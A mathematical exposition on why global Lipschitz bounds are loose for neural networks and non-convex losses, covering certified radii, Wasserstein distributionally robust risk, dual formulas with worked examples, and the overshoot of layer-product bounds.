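# Why global Lipschitz bounds are loose for neural networks and non-convex losses, and which robustness bounds hold

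## Lipschitz constants and the two guarantees they give

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The function f(x) = 3x + 1 has constant 3, so moving x by 0.1 moves f(x) by exactly 0.3. For a neural network, the constant limits how much a small change to the input, such as faint noise on an image, can change the output. It gives two robustness guarantees, a distance around a single input within which the predicted class cannot change and a ceiling on the average loss when the whole data set shifts. Both are correct whenever L is correct, but for neural networks they tend to overstate the effect of a disturbance, sometimes by a very large factor.

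Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first applied the Lipschitz constant to this problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that changes too small to see could make an image classifier err, and they looked for an explanation in how much each layer can amplify a disturbance. They computed bounds on this amplification for the layers of AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, and got values between 2.75 and 11. Over the next decade, stronger attacks broke one defence after another, and some researchers turned to networks designed to have a small constant, as Brau, Piras and colleagues recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026).

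### Slopes and norms

Written out, the condition is

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\|\le L\,\|u-v\|\quad\text{for every pair of inputs }u,v.$$

The smallest such L is the global Lipschitz constant. If u and v are restricted to a region, such as a ball around one input, the smallest L is the local constant for that region. For example, the function x² has no finite global constant, because its slope grows without limit, but its local constant on the interval from −1 to 1 is 2. Brau and colleagues point out that standard dot-product attention, the central layer of transformer models, has no finite global constant either.

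For a differentiable function with a single output on a convex region, L equals the largest gradient norm in the region; Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the formal statement in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The global constant therefore measures how steep the function is at its steepest point in the whole input space. Most problems with global bounds arise because the constant doesn't indicate where that point is or whether any data are near it.

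The constant also depends on how one measures distance. The usual choices are the p-norms, $\|x\|_p=(\sum_i|x_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates, and the ∞-norm is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. The dual norm of w is the largest value of the inner product w·u over all u of length 1 in the original norm. The dual of the p-norm is the q-norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Lipschitz constant of a linear function w·x is exactly the dual norm of w. For w = (3, 4), the constant is 5 when distance is measured in the 2-norm, 7 in the ∞-norm, and 4 in the 1-norm.

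The choice of norm matters far more in high dimensions. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. A linear function with weight 0.01 on each of them has a Lipschitz constant of 0.55 in the Euclidean norm and 30.7 in the largest-change norm. Each constant measures sensitivity only relative to its own norm, so constants for different norms can't be meaningfully compared.

### From input to loss

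A classifier network turns an input x into a list of raw class scores, the logits z(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest, so logits of (4, 1, 0.5) have margin 3. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A ReLU network computes its logits by alternating affine maps Wx + b with the rectified linear unit max(0, t), which acts on each coordinate separately. A unit is off, with output zero, when its input is negative, and it passes the input through unchanged when it is positive. The network is a single affine function on any region of input space where no unit switches on or off. Such a region is called a cell, and the network's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope on any cell.

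Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. The standard choice for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the true class y:

$$\ell(z,y)=-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of softmax probabilities minus a vector with 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere. Two probability vectors are never more than √2 apart in Euclidean distance, so cross-entropy has Lipschitz constant √2 in the logits. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives this proof, and *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) gives the version for any p-norm, with constant $2^{1/q}$. The gradient's length comes near √2 only when the network puts almost all its probability on a single wrong class. With two classes and a probability of 0.9 on the right one, the length is 0.14,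 a tenth of the worst case.

If one function has Lipschitz constant A and a second has constant B, applying one after the other gives a function with constant at most AB. The loss, as a function of the input, therefore has a constant at most √2 times the network's.

Cross-entropy is convex in the logits: a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. If the logits are affine in the input, as in logistic regression, the loss is also convex in the input. If a ReLU network computes the logits, the loss is generally not convex in the input. For example, suppose a network has one input and two classes. The logit of the true class is fixed at 0.5. The other logit is max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and then stays at 1. The loss is 0.474 for x ≤ 0 and 0.974 for x ≥ 1. Convexity would require the loss at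 x = 1 to be at most 0.724, the average of the losses at 0 and 2, but it is 0.974. "Non-convex loss" here means non-convex in the input, even though the same loss is convex in the logits.

### The certified radius of one input

Suppose the network has constant L, with Euclidean distance for both inputs and logits, and someone moves the input by δ. The logit vector then moves by some Δ of length at most L‖δ‖. The gap between the winning class and a given rival shrinks fastest when the winner's score falls by some amount a while the rival's rises by a. That takes a logit movement of length √2·a and closes the gap by 2a, so the gap shrinks by at most √2 times the length of Δ. The same holds for every rival. Writing M(x) for the margin, the predicted class cannot change as long as

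$$\|\delta\|<\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, it is about 1.06. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. For other $p$-norms, the √2 becomes $2^{1/q}$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. This factor is 2 for the $\ell_\infty$ norm (the largest absolute change) and 1 for the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute changes).

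The radius is a lower bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. It guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so if the network misclassifies x, a large certified radius means it stays wrong throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues rightly distinguish robustness from certifiability. A network can be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, and a linear classifier can be easy to fool even though it is easy to certify, since its distance to the boundary has a simple formula.

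A large margin guarantees little robustness if the Lipschitz constant is also large. Brau and colleagues map the margin around one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, for an ordinary network (a ResNet-56) and for a network whose constant is 1 by design. The ordinary network starts with a margin of 10.2 and loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07. By the formula, its constant must therefore be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or roughly 100. The other network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

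### The average loss when the data shift

The second guarantee covers a whole data set. It limits how much the average loss can rise when the inputs a model receives in use follow a different distribution from the sample used to build it, since the two rarely match exactly. Distributionally robust optimization takes the worst average loss over every distribution in some neighbourhood of the data. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, name Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order under uncertain demand as the field's usual starting point.

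A neighbourhood needs a distance between distributions, and the one used here is the Wasserstein distance. Picture one distribution as a pile of earth and the other as the shape the pile should end up in. A transport plan π lists how much earth goes from each place z to each place z′, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. For an order p between 1 and ∞,

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\int\|z'-z\|^p\,d\pi(z',z)\Big)^{1/p},$$

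where π ranges over all plans that turn P into Q. With p = 1 this is the average distance that the earth travels. With p = 2 it is the root mean square distance, which penalises long hauls more. For p = ∞ the formula changes to the longest distance that any of the earth travels, again under the best plan (strictly, ignoring a set of probability zero). Say the data are two points, at 0 and 10, and the second moves to 12. Then W₁ is 1, W₂ is 1.41 and W∞ is 2.

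The worst-case risk is the largest average loss over all distributions within distance ε of the observed data $P_N$:

$$R_p(\varepsilon)=\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P_N)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell].$$

The number ε is the transport budget. Labels stay fixed, which *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) ensures by making the transport cost of changing a label infinite. For p = ∞, the budget applies to each input separately, and *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) shows that the worst-case risk is essentially the average of the worst losses within distance ε of each data point. Most published attacks on classifiers use this setting. For p = 1, the budget limits only the average distance moved, so an adversary can leave most inputs unchanged and move a few very far.

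The Lipschitz certificate for this risk takes two lines to derive. Let L now be the constant of the loss as a function of the input, and take a plan that carries the data to Q at an average distance of at most ε. Every bit of probability that travels from z to z′ raises the loss by at most L times the distance it covers. Averaging over the plan,

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-\mathbb E_{P_N}[\ell]=\int\big(\ell(z')-\ell(z)\big)\,d\pi\ \le\ L\int\|z'-z\|\,d\pi\ \le\ L\varepsilon.$$

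The worst-case risk is therefore at most the average loss on the data plus Lε. If the average loss is 0.3, the Lipschitz constant is 2 and the budget ε is 0.1, no admissible shift can raise the average loss above 0.5. The argument is for p = 1, but it also covers the other orders, because W₁ is never larger than $W_p$ and any distribution within ε in $W_p$ is therefore within ε in W₁. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues prove the general statement this way in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019). The loss doesn't have to be convex or differentiable.

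In high dimension, the budget ε may have to be large, and ε multiplies any error in L. To cover the unknown true distribution, ε must be at least that distribution's distance from the sample. Kuhn and colleagues cite results that put this distance at the order of $N^{-1/m}$ for N data points in m dimensions. With m = 10, halving the distance takes about a thousand times as much data.

### Valid bounds and tight bounds

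An upper bound is valid if the true value never exceeds it, tight if the true value reaches it, and loose if the true value stays well below it. The certified radius is a lower bound on a distance, so it is valid if the true distance is never smaller and loose if the true distance is much larger. Replacing L with a larger number keeps both guarantees valid but weakens them. Replacing it with a smaller number can invalidate them, because the formula then returns a radius within which the class may well change. For example, earlier papers gave the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, as 1. Luo and colleagues show that it is 1/4, so the earlier bound was valid but four times too large. Szegedy and colleagues correctly concluded from their layer bounds that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not prove that any exist.

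The Lipschitz bound is sometimes tight. For the loss 2x on the whole real line, moving every data point up by ε raises the average loss by exactly 2ε, which is Lε. A duality argument shows that the bound is also tight for convex losses on unbounded data. It is loose for the one-input network above, whose loss is steepest just below x = 1, where the slope of 0.622 sets the global constant. With a single data point of the true class at x = −2 and an average budget of 1, the certificate bounds the risk by 0.474 + 0.622 = 1.096, but the true worst-case risk is 0.641. The certified radius is also loose. The margin at x = −2 is 0.5 and the network's constant is 1, which gives a radius of 0.35, but the decision boundary is 2.5 away, at x = 0.5.

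Four things go wrong in this example, and they have different remedies. First, the steepest part of the loss may be out of reach from the data, or too far away for the added loss to justify the distance. From x = −2, an adversary must cross a flat stretch of length 2 before the loss rises, and even the best destination, x = 1, adds only 0.5 to the loss for 3 units of distance. A data point at x = 3 already has the highest loss, so no shift can make it worse. Second, the constant may be an overestimate. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives 2 for this network instead of 1, and the further factor of √2 for cross-entropy gives 2.83 for the loss, whose true constant is 0.622. Third, the loss levels off while the certificate keeps growing with the budget. With a budget of 10, the certificate allows the loss to rise by 6.2, but no input has a loss more than 0.5 above the starting value.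 Chu raises the same issue for the building blocks of networks, where ReLU and the bounded function tanh share the constant 1 but are not equally robust. Fourth, the certificate may assume a different kind of budget from the one the attack uses. An adversary with an average budget of 1 can move a third of the probability from −2 to 1 and leave the rest in place, which raises the risk to 0.641. An attacker who may move each input by at most 1 can get only as far as −1, where the loss has not changed. Le and colleagues find this mismatch in the literature on neural networks, where the certificates assume average budgets and the standard attacks use per-input ones.

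## When the certificate is exact, and how non-convexity breaks it

The Lipschitz certificate adds Lε to the average loss, as if every unit of transport could increase the loss at its maximum rate. But an adversary has to start from the data and may never reach the region where the loss is steepest. For an average budget (p = 1), a duality formula gives the exact worst-case risk, which can be compared with the certificate. The two are equal for every convex loss on unbounded data, but for a non-convex loss they can differ at every budget, even with one input and one data point.

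### The dual formula

Let the data points x₁, …, x_N have probability 1/N each, and write ℓ(z) for the loss at input z with the label fixed. Take any distribution Q within the budget, and a plan π that carries the data to Q over an average distance of at most ε. For any number λ ≥ 0, subtract λ times the distance and add it back:

$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\int\big(\ell(z')-\lambda\|z'-z\|\big)\,d\pi+\lambda\int\|z'-z\|\,d\pi\ \le\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_{z}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-x_i\|\big]+\lambda\varepsilon.$$

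It helps to think of λ as a price on distance. The supremum is the best net result an adversary can get from x_i when each unit of distance costs λ, and no plan does better than sending every point to its best destination. The right-hand side doesn't mention Q, so it bounds the worst-case risk for every λ, and the best such bound is the smallest one. That bound turns out to be exact:

$$R_1(\varepsilon)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_{z}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\|z-x_i\|\big]\Big\}.$$

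The equality replaces a search over all distributions with a search over one number. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) proved it in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* for every finite order p and any loss that takes the higher value wherever it jumps. For order p, ε and the distance are both raised to the power p.

Their proof constructs the worst distribution. At the minimising λ, a data point may have several equally good destinations, some near and some far. If the near ones use less than the budget and the far ones use more, a suitable mixture uses exactly ε, and both steps of the inequality above become equalities. If even the farthest ones leave some budget unused, the adversary uses up the rest by sending a tiny share of the probability very far. When a worst distribution exists, at least one splits no more than one data point between two destinations,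 so it has at most N + 1 points.

Setting λ = L in the formula gives the Lipschitz certificate. Moving x_i raises the loss by at most L times the distance moved, so each supremum is attained at x_i and equals ℓ(x_i). The expression then equals the average loss plus Lε. The certificate is therefore exact if and only if no smaller λ gives a lower value. Replacing L with a smaller λ reduces the first term by (L − λ)ε, but it can also raise the suprema. Each one rises by the maximum, over all moves of x_i, of the loss increase minus λ times the distance moved.

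For each fixed λ, the expression is a straight line in ε. The worst-case risk is the minimum of these lines, so it is concave in the budget ε, meaning each additional unit of transport adds at most as much loss as the previous one.

### Convex losses on unbounded space

Suppose the loss ℓ is convex and the inputs range over all of $\mathbb R^m$. For a data point x and a unit vector u, convexity means that the average slope (ℓ(x + tu) − ℓ(x))/t never decreases as t grows. Its limit is the same for every x, and the largest limit over all directions u is L. The largest limit is L because, if the loss rises with slope s between two inputs, its slope stays at least s along the same line beyond the input with the higher loss.

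At any price λ below L, some direction therefore exists in which the loss eventually outruns the cost λt by an unlimited amount. The supremum is infinite, so λ = L is the minimiser and

$$R_1(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(x_i)+L\varepsilon .$$

Kuhn and colleagues state this for every convex loss on $\mathbb R^m$. It holds even for the squared loss x², where L is infinite. Moving probability 1/n from 0 to εn raises the average loss by ε²n, which grows without limit as n increases, so the worst-case risk is also infinite for any positive budget ε.

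They also construct distributions that approach the worst case by the same method of moving a vanishing share of the probability ever farther. Suppose the loss is max(0, x − 1), with one data point at 0 and a budget of 0.5 on the average distance moved. Moving the whole point to 0.5 leaves the loss at zero. Moving a tenth of the probability to 5 raises the average loss to 0.4. Moving a hundredth to 50 raises it to 0.49, and a thousandth to 500 raises it to 0.499. The limit is 0.5, which is Lε, though no single distribution reaches it. The limit is the same if the data point starts at −100, where moving a small share s of the probability over a distance 0.5/s gives an average loss of 0.5 − 101s. With a convex loss, a long flat stretch around the data therefore gives no protection against an average budget.

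Under these conditions, a distribution can attain the worst case. For the loss 2x, shifting every point by ε attains it, and Gao and Kleywegt give a similar example. Kuhn and colleagues' added claim that no distribution ever attains it is therefore too strong.

Logistic regression is the standard application. Its loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) with labels y = ±1, is convex in x, and its Lipschitz constant is the dual norm of w. For w = (3, 4) and Euclidean distance, that norm is 5, so with a budget of ε = 0.1 the worst-case average loss is exactly 0.5 higher than the ordinary average loss, whatever the data are. Training on the worst-case risk is therefore the same as ordinary training with a familiar regularisation penalty, ε times the dual norm of the weights.

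An exact certificate can be hard to compute. Kuhn and colleagues consider the convex loss $\mu\cdot x+\|\Sigma^{1/2}x\|_2$, with a vector μ and a matrix Σ, and measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. Finding L then means maximising the 1-norm over an ellipsoid, which is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

### Bounded inputs

The convex argument can fail on a bounded domain, where the data may not be able to move far enough to raise the loss by the full amount. Take the loss x on the interval [0, 1], with all the data at 1. The loss is linear with L = 1, so the certificate allows a rise of ε, but the loss is already at its maximum. The dual formula gives the correct worst-case loss of 1, at λ = 0. If the data have mean m instead, the worst-case rise is min(ε, 1 − m), which reaches 1 − m when every point has moved to 1.

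Limiting the inputs on one side can be enough to make the certificate loose. Kuhn and colleagues return to the loss max(0, x − 1) with the data point at 0, but allow only inputs up to 2. The input space is still unbounded below, but the loss is flat there. The adversary now does best by moving probability mass to 2, which raises the loss by 1 over a distance of 2. For budgets ε up to 2, the worst-case rise is therefore ε/2, half of what it was without the limit, while L is still 1.

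The certificate can be loose even for a linear loss when the data are bounded, as pixel values are between black and white. For example, the linear function from the previous section gives every value of a small colour image the same positive weight and has Lipschitz constant 30.7 in the largest-change norm. If this function is the loss and half of an image's values are already at their maximum, only the other half can rise. The loss can then increase from that image with a slope of at most 15.4, so the certificate is loose by a factor of two.

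### A loss with a kink

On unbounded inputs, non-convexity alone can do the damage. Le and colleagues give a simple counterexample:

$$\ell(x)=\begin{cases}|x| & \text{if } |x|\le1,\\ \tfrac12|x|+\tfrac12 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The loss rises with slope 1 up to a distance of 1 from zero in either direction, and with slope ½ beyond that. Its global Lipschitz constant is 1. It isn't convex, because the slope falls at distance 1.

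Suppose the only data point is at 2, where the loss is 1.5. To the right, the loss rises forever with slope ½. To the left, it first falls and returns to 1.5 only at −2, 4 units away. Moving the point therefore raises the loss by at most half a unit per unit of distance, so the worst-case rise is exactly ε/2 for every budget ε, while the certificate is ε. The dual formula gives the same result, because at λ = ½ the maximum of the loss minus λ times the distance moved is 1.5, the loss at the data point, and for any smaller λ the supremum is infinite.

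The result depends on where the data point lies. Move it to 0, where the loss is 0. For prices between ½ and 1, the best destination is the kink at distance 1, with a net gain of 1 − λ, and the formula becomes

$$\lambda\varepsilon+(1-\lambda)=1+\lambda(\varepsilon-1).$$

If ε is below 1, the minimum is at λ = 1 and the worst-case rise is ε, so the certificate is exact. If ε is above 1, the minimum is at λ = ½ and the rise is ε/2 + ½. The adversary achieves this by moving the whole data point to ε.

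Now put half of the probability at 0 and half at 2, so the average loss is 0.75. For λ between ½ and 1, only the half at 0 can yield a net gain, so the worst-case rise in average loss is the minimum of λε + ½(1 − λ) over that range. This equals ε for budgets up to ½ and ε/2 + ¼ for larger ones. At ε = 5, the adversary uses the first 0.5 of the budget to move the half at 0 to the kink, which adds 0.5 to the average loss. The remaining 4.5 can raise the loss only at slope ½, which adds 2.25. The total rise is 2.75, while the certificate's bound is 5.

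### The slope from the data and the slope at infinity

Two numbers, neither of them the global constant, control these results. The slope from the data is the largest rise in loss per unit of distance that starts at a data point and ends anywhere:

$$S=\max_i\ \sup_{z\ne x_i}\frac{\ell(z)-\ell(x_i)}{\|z-x_i\|}.$$

The slope at infinity is the rise per unit of distance that persists as the end point moves arbitrarily far away:

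$$\kappa=\limsup_{\|z\|\to\infty}\frac{\ell(z)-\ell(x_0)}{\|z-x_0\|}.$$

The choice of x₀ doesn't matter. If either number comes out negative, replace it with zero, and on a bounded domain set κ to zero. Gao and Kleywegt introduced κ under the name of growth rate. In general κ ≤ S ≤ L, and the dual formula gives

$$\kappa\varepsilon\ \le\ R_1(\varepsilon)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(x_i)\ \le\ S\varepsilon\ \le\ L\varepsilon .$$

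The upper bound Sε comes from setting λ = S, the lowest price at which no data point can make a net gain. The lower bound holds because any price below κ makes the supremum infinite. Plotted against the budget, the worst-case risk is thus a concave curve that starts out with slope S and flattens towards slope κ. For the kinked loss, the three placements of the data give:

| Data | S | κ | Worst-case rise | Rise at ε = 5 | Certificate's rise at ε = 5 |
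|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all at 2 | ½ | ½ | ε/2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| all at 0 | 1 | ½ | ε up to ε = 1, then ε/2 + ½ | 3 | 5 |
| half at 0, half at 2 | 1 | ½ | ε up to ε = ½, then ε/2 + ¼ | 2.75 | 5 |

The global certificate is exact at every budget if and only if κ = L, meaning that the steepest slope anywhere is also found arbitrarily far out. Convex losses on $\mathbb R^m$ always satisfy this, and so do some non-convex ones, such as the truncated pinball loss for classification. This loss rises without limit as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, and levels off at a small positive value for points far on the correct side. The levelling off makes it non-convex, but the certificate is still exact because the steep side continues indefinitely.

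If S = κ, the rise is κε at every budget. The data point at 2 is an example, with κ equal to half the global constant. Gao and Kleywegt prove that λ = κ is optimal at every budget exactly when no data point can gain more than κ per unit of distance. If some data point can gain more, the optimal λ is larger than κ at all sufficiently small budgets.

If S is larger than κ, the rise equals Sε only up to a certain budget. If a data point has probability μ and its farthest destination with slope S is at distance d, the adversary can use at most μd of the budget on that point at slope S. The sum of these amounts over all data points is the largest budget at which the rise equals Sε. For the data at 0 and 2, the sum is ½ × 1, which matches the table.

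That largest budget can be zero. Gao and Kleywegt give the example of the loss 1 + x − 1/(x + 1) for x ≥ 0, with the data at 0. The slope is 2 at the data point and falls towards 1 as x grows, so S = L = 2 and κ = 1. The optimal λ is 1 + 1/(ε + 1)², which falls from 2 towards 1 as the budget grows. The worst-case rise is ε + ε/(ε + 1). It is 0.191 at a budget of 0.1, where the certificate gives 0.2, and 9.9 at a budget of 9, where the certificate gives 18. The certificate is nearly right for small budgets here, but it isn't exact for any positive budget.

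In the one-input network from the previous section, with its data point at −2, S is 1/6 and κ is 0, so the rise is ε/6 for budgets ε up to 3 and constant for larger budgets.

The slope from the data can be finite even when L is infinite. For example, the misclassification loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet the dual formula applies. Gao and Kleywegt show that the worst distribution for losses of this kind is greedy, so here it moves the points nearest to the boundary across first. Suppose ten correctly classified points lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 from the boundary. An average budget of 0.05 allows 0.5 units of movement in total, which is enough to move the two nearest points and two thirds of the third point's mass across. The worst-case error rate is therefore 26.7%. The slope from the data is 1/0.1 = 10, which gives a valid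 bound of 50%.

S is hard to compute for a neural network. Computing it requires finding the best destination in the whole input space from every data point, and a search that misses it returns a value that is too small, which makes the bound invalid.

### Published conditions for equality

Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, also replace the global constant with one that starts from the data. Their weak Lipschitz property requires

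$$|\ell(z)-\ell(x_i)|\le L_{\text{data}}\,\|z-x_i\|\quad\text{for every data point }x_i\text{ and every }z.$$

They prove that the average loss plus $L_{\text{data}}\varepsilon$ bounds the worst-case risk. One of their examples is the loss t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t) with t = βz, for z and β between 0 and 1. Its slope is unbounded near z = 0, so the global certificate is useless. With β = ½ and one data point at z = ½, however, $L_{\text{data}}$ is 1.12, and the bound is exact for every budget ε below ½.

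The absolute value makes the property two-sided, so it limits falls in the loss as well as rises. This loosens the bound for the kinked loss. From the data point at 2, the loss falls by 1.5 over the distance of 2 to 0, so $L_{\text{data}}$ is 0.75 even though no rise is steeper than 0.5. At a budget of 4, the two-sided constant bounds the risk by 4.5 and the global constant by 5.5, while the true worst-case risk is 3.5. For p = 1, the proof doesn't use the part of the inequality that limits falls. Dropping the absolute value turns $L_{\text{data}}$ into S, which makes the bound exact in this example.

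Chu and colleagues also show that equality holds if every data point has destinations at least ε away where the loss increase per unit of distance comes arbitrarily close to $L_{\text{data}}$. Unlike a condition on κ, this condition depends on the budget ε, so it can show that a bound is exact for small ε even when it isn't for large ε. Their example is a loss that rises from 0 to 1 with slope ½ as x goes from −1 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. From x = 0, the bound with slope ½ is exact up to a budget of 1. From x = −3, the best destination gains 1 over a distance of 4, so the bound with slope ¼ is exact up to a budget of 4.

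The condition is stricter than necessary because it applies to every data point. With half of the data at 0 and half at 2, the kinked loss fails the condition at every budget, since no point reachable from 2 has a slope near 1. The rise still equals ε up to a budget of ½, because the adversary can use the whole budget on the half at 0. For data points with different slopes, Chu and colleagues give a lower bound of the average slope times ε and an upper bound of the largest slope times ε. Here the one-sided slopes are 1 and ½, so the rise is between 0.75ε and ε for budgets up to 1. It equals the upper bound until ε = ½ and the lower bound at ε = 1.

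Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, give two conditions, each of which is supposed to make the rise equal to Lε. The first, κ = L, is correct. The second, meant to cover bounded data as well, also needs a limit on ε, which the lemma omits. It requires a point z₀ from which the loss rises with slope L towards destinations at least some fixed distance away, and it requires the data to have positive probability in every neighbourhood of z₀. The kinked loss with data at 0 and 2 meets this condition, with z₀ = 0 and the kink as the destination, but the rise equals ε only up to a budget of ½. At a budget of 5, the rise is 2.75. On a closed and bounded domain, the claim can't hold for large ε because a continuous loss has a maximum there.

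If no single point carries positive probability, the equality can fail at every positive budget. Take a loss that is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 beyond that, so L = 1, with data spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 0. The second condition holds with z₀ = 0. An adversary does best by moving the points nearest to 0 up to x = 1. Moving a share a of the data this way uses a + a²/2 of the budget and raises the expected loss by a, so the rise is always below ε. A budget of 0.1 allows a share of 0.095, and a budget of 1 allows 0.732. The condition of Liu and colleagues does establish that the ratio of the rise to ε tends to L as the budget shrinks to zero.

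### Bounding the slack with the convex envelope

Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, ask how loose the certificate can be when equality fails. They bound the slack, which is the certificate minus the true worst-case risk, by comparing the loss with its convex envelope, the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds it. Let $\bar L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the envelope, and let G be the average gap between the loss and the envelope at the data points. The worst-case risk of the loss is at least that of the envelope. The envelope is convex, so its own certificate is exact:

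$$R_1(\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(x_i)-G+\bar L\varepsilon .$$

The worst-case risk is also never below the average loss. Subtracting the larger of the two lower bounds from the certificate gives

$$\text{slack}\ \le\ L\varepsilon-\max\big(0,\ \bar L\varepsilon-G\big).$$

If the loss is convex, it is its own envelope, so $\bar L=L$, the gap G is 0 and the slack is zero. The envelope of the kinked loss is |x|/2, which has Lipschitz constant ½. At the data point 2, the loss is 1.5 and the envelope is 1, so G = 0.5. For a budget of 4, the slack is at most 4 − (2 − 0.5) = 2.5. The true slack is 2, because the certificate bounds the rise by 4 and the actual rise is 2. If the data point is 0 instead, the gap is zero, the bound on the slack is 2 and the true slack is 1.5.

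The bound is informative here because the kinked loss keeps rising in both directions. If a loss on $\mathbb R^m$ is bounded above, its envelope is constant and the slack bound is Lε. The bound can be just as uninformative when the certificate is exact. Take the loss max(0, x₁ − |x₂|), which a small ReLU network can compute, and measure distance in the 1-norm. The global constant is 1, and the loss rises with slope 1 indefinitely along the x₁ axis, so κ = L and the true slack is zero at every budget. But from any point, moving far enough in either direction along x₂ brings the loss to zero. A convex function below this loss therefore can't be positive anywhere, so the envelope is zero and the slack bound is ε, its largest possible value. The certificate is exact here because the steepest part of the loss extends to infinity.

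Cranko and colleagues say that they characterise the slack tightly for a large family of non-convex losses, meaning that some data distribution attains their bound on the slack. Their proof puts all the data at a point where the loss is at its maximum. No shift can raise the loss from there, so all of Lε is slack. A slack bound can therefore be tight in this sense even when the certificate is as loose as possible.

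They also tested the certificate in a simulation with 100 random classifiers, each a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian bumps centred on MNIST images of handwritten digits, with weights drawn uniformly from −2 to 2. For each classifier, the certificate nearly equalled the average loss under a gradient-based attack on the individual images. This is good evidence that the certificate is accurate for smooth functions of this type at the budgets they tried. This close match can't extend to large budgets, because a sum of Gaussian bumps fades to zero far from its centres and its slope at infinity is zero. The result is also weak evidence about trained deep networks, because these classifiers were random and a trained network's steepest slopes may lie far from any data.

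## The gap between the true constant and the one that is computed

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is hard to compute, so most certificates use an upper bound instead. The easiest bound to compute is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. It is always valid, but on trained networks whose true constant is at least approximately known, it has been between 1.3 and about 1,100 times too large. Tighter methods reduce this error, and an exact search eliminates it for networks with a few dozen hidden units. Distances are Euclidean unless otherwise stated.

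### Why multiplying the layers overshoots

A weight matrix W stretches some directions more than others. Its largest stretch, the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, is the Lipschitz constant of the layer Wx + b. ReLU has constant 1, so for a network with K weight matrices the rule for composed functions gives

$$L\le\|W_K\|_2\cdots\|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2 .$$

The right-hand side is the layer-product bound. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) show that this bound is exact only if the direction each layer amplifies most comes out of the ReLU as the direction the next layer amplifies most. They also show that these directions tend not to line up in practice.

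Suppose a network's first layer is diag(10, 0.1), its second is diag(0.1, 10), and there is a ReLU between them. Each matrix has norm 10, so the product of the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 100. But the first layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second layer divides it by 10, and the reverse happens to the second coordinate. The network computes (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)), whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

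This error comes from how the weights are written. For positive a, ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x), so dividing a unit's incoming weights by a and multiplying its outgoing weights by a leaves the network's output unchanged. Taking a = 10 for the first unit and a = 0.1 for the second turns both layers into the identity, and the product falls to 1. Rescaling the other way can make the bound arbitrarily large, as Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*. Their search for the best rescaling of a three-layer network for handwritten digits lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite method, of the kind described below, reached 17.88 in just under five minutes, so rescaling alone achieved over half of the semidefinite method's improvement.

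Rescaling doesn't always help. The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is a network with first-layer weights (1, −1) and second-layer weights (1, 1). Each layer has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, and no rescaling of the units makes it smaller. The true constant is 1. The product is larger because it includes the weights of both units, while at most one unit is active for any input.

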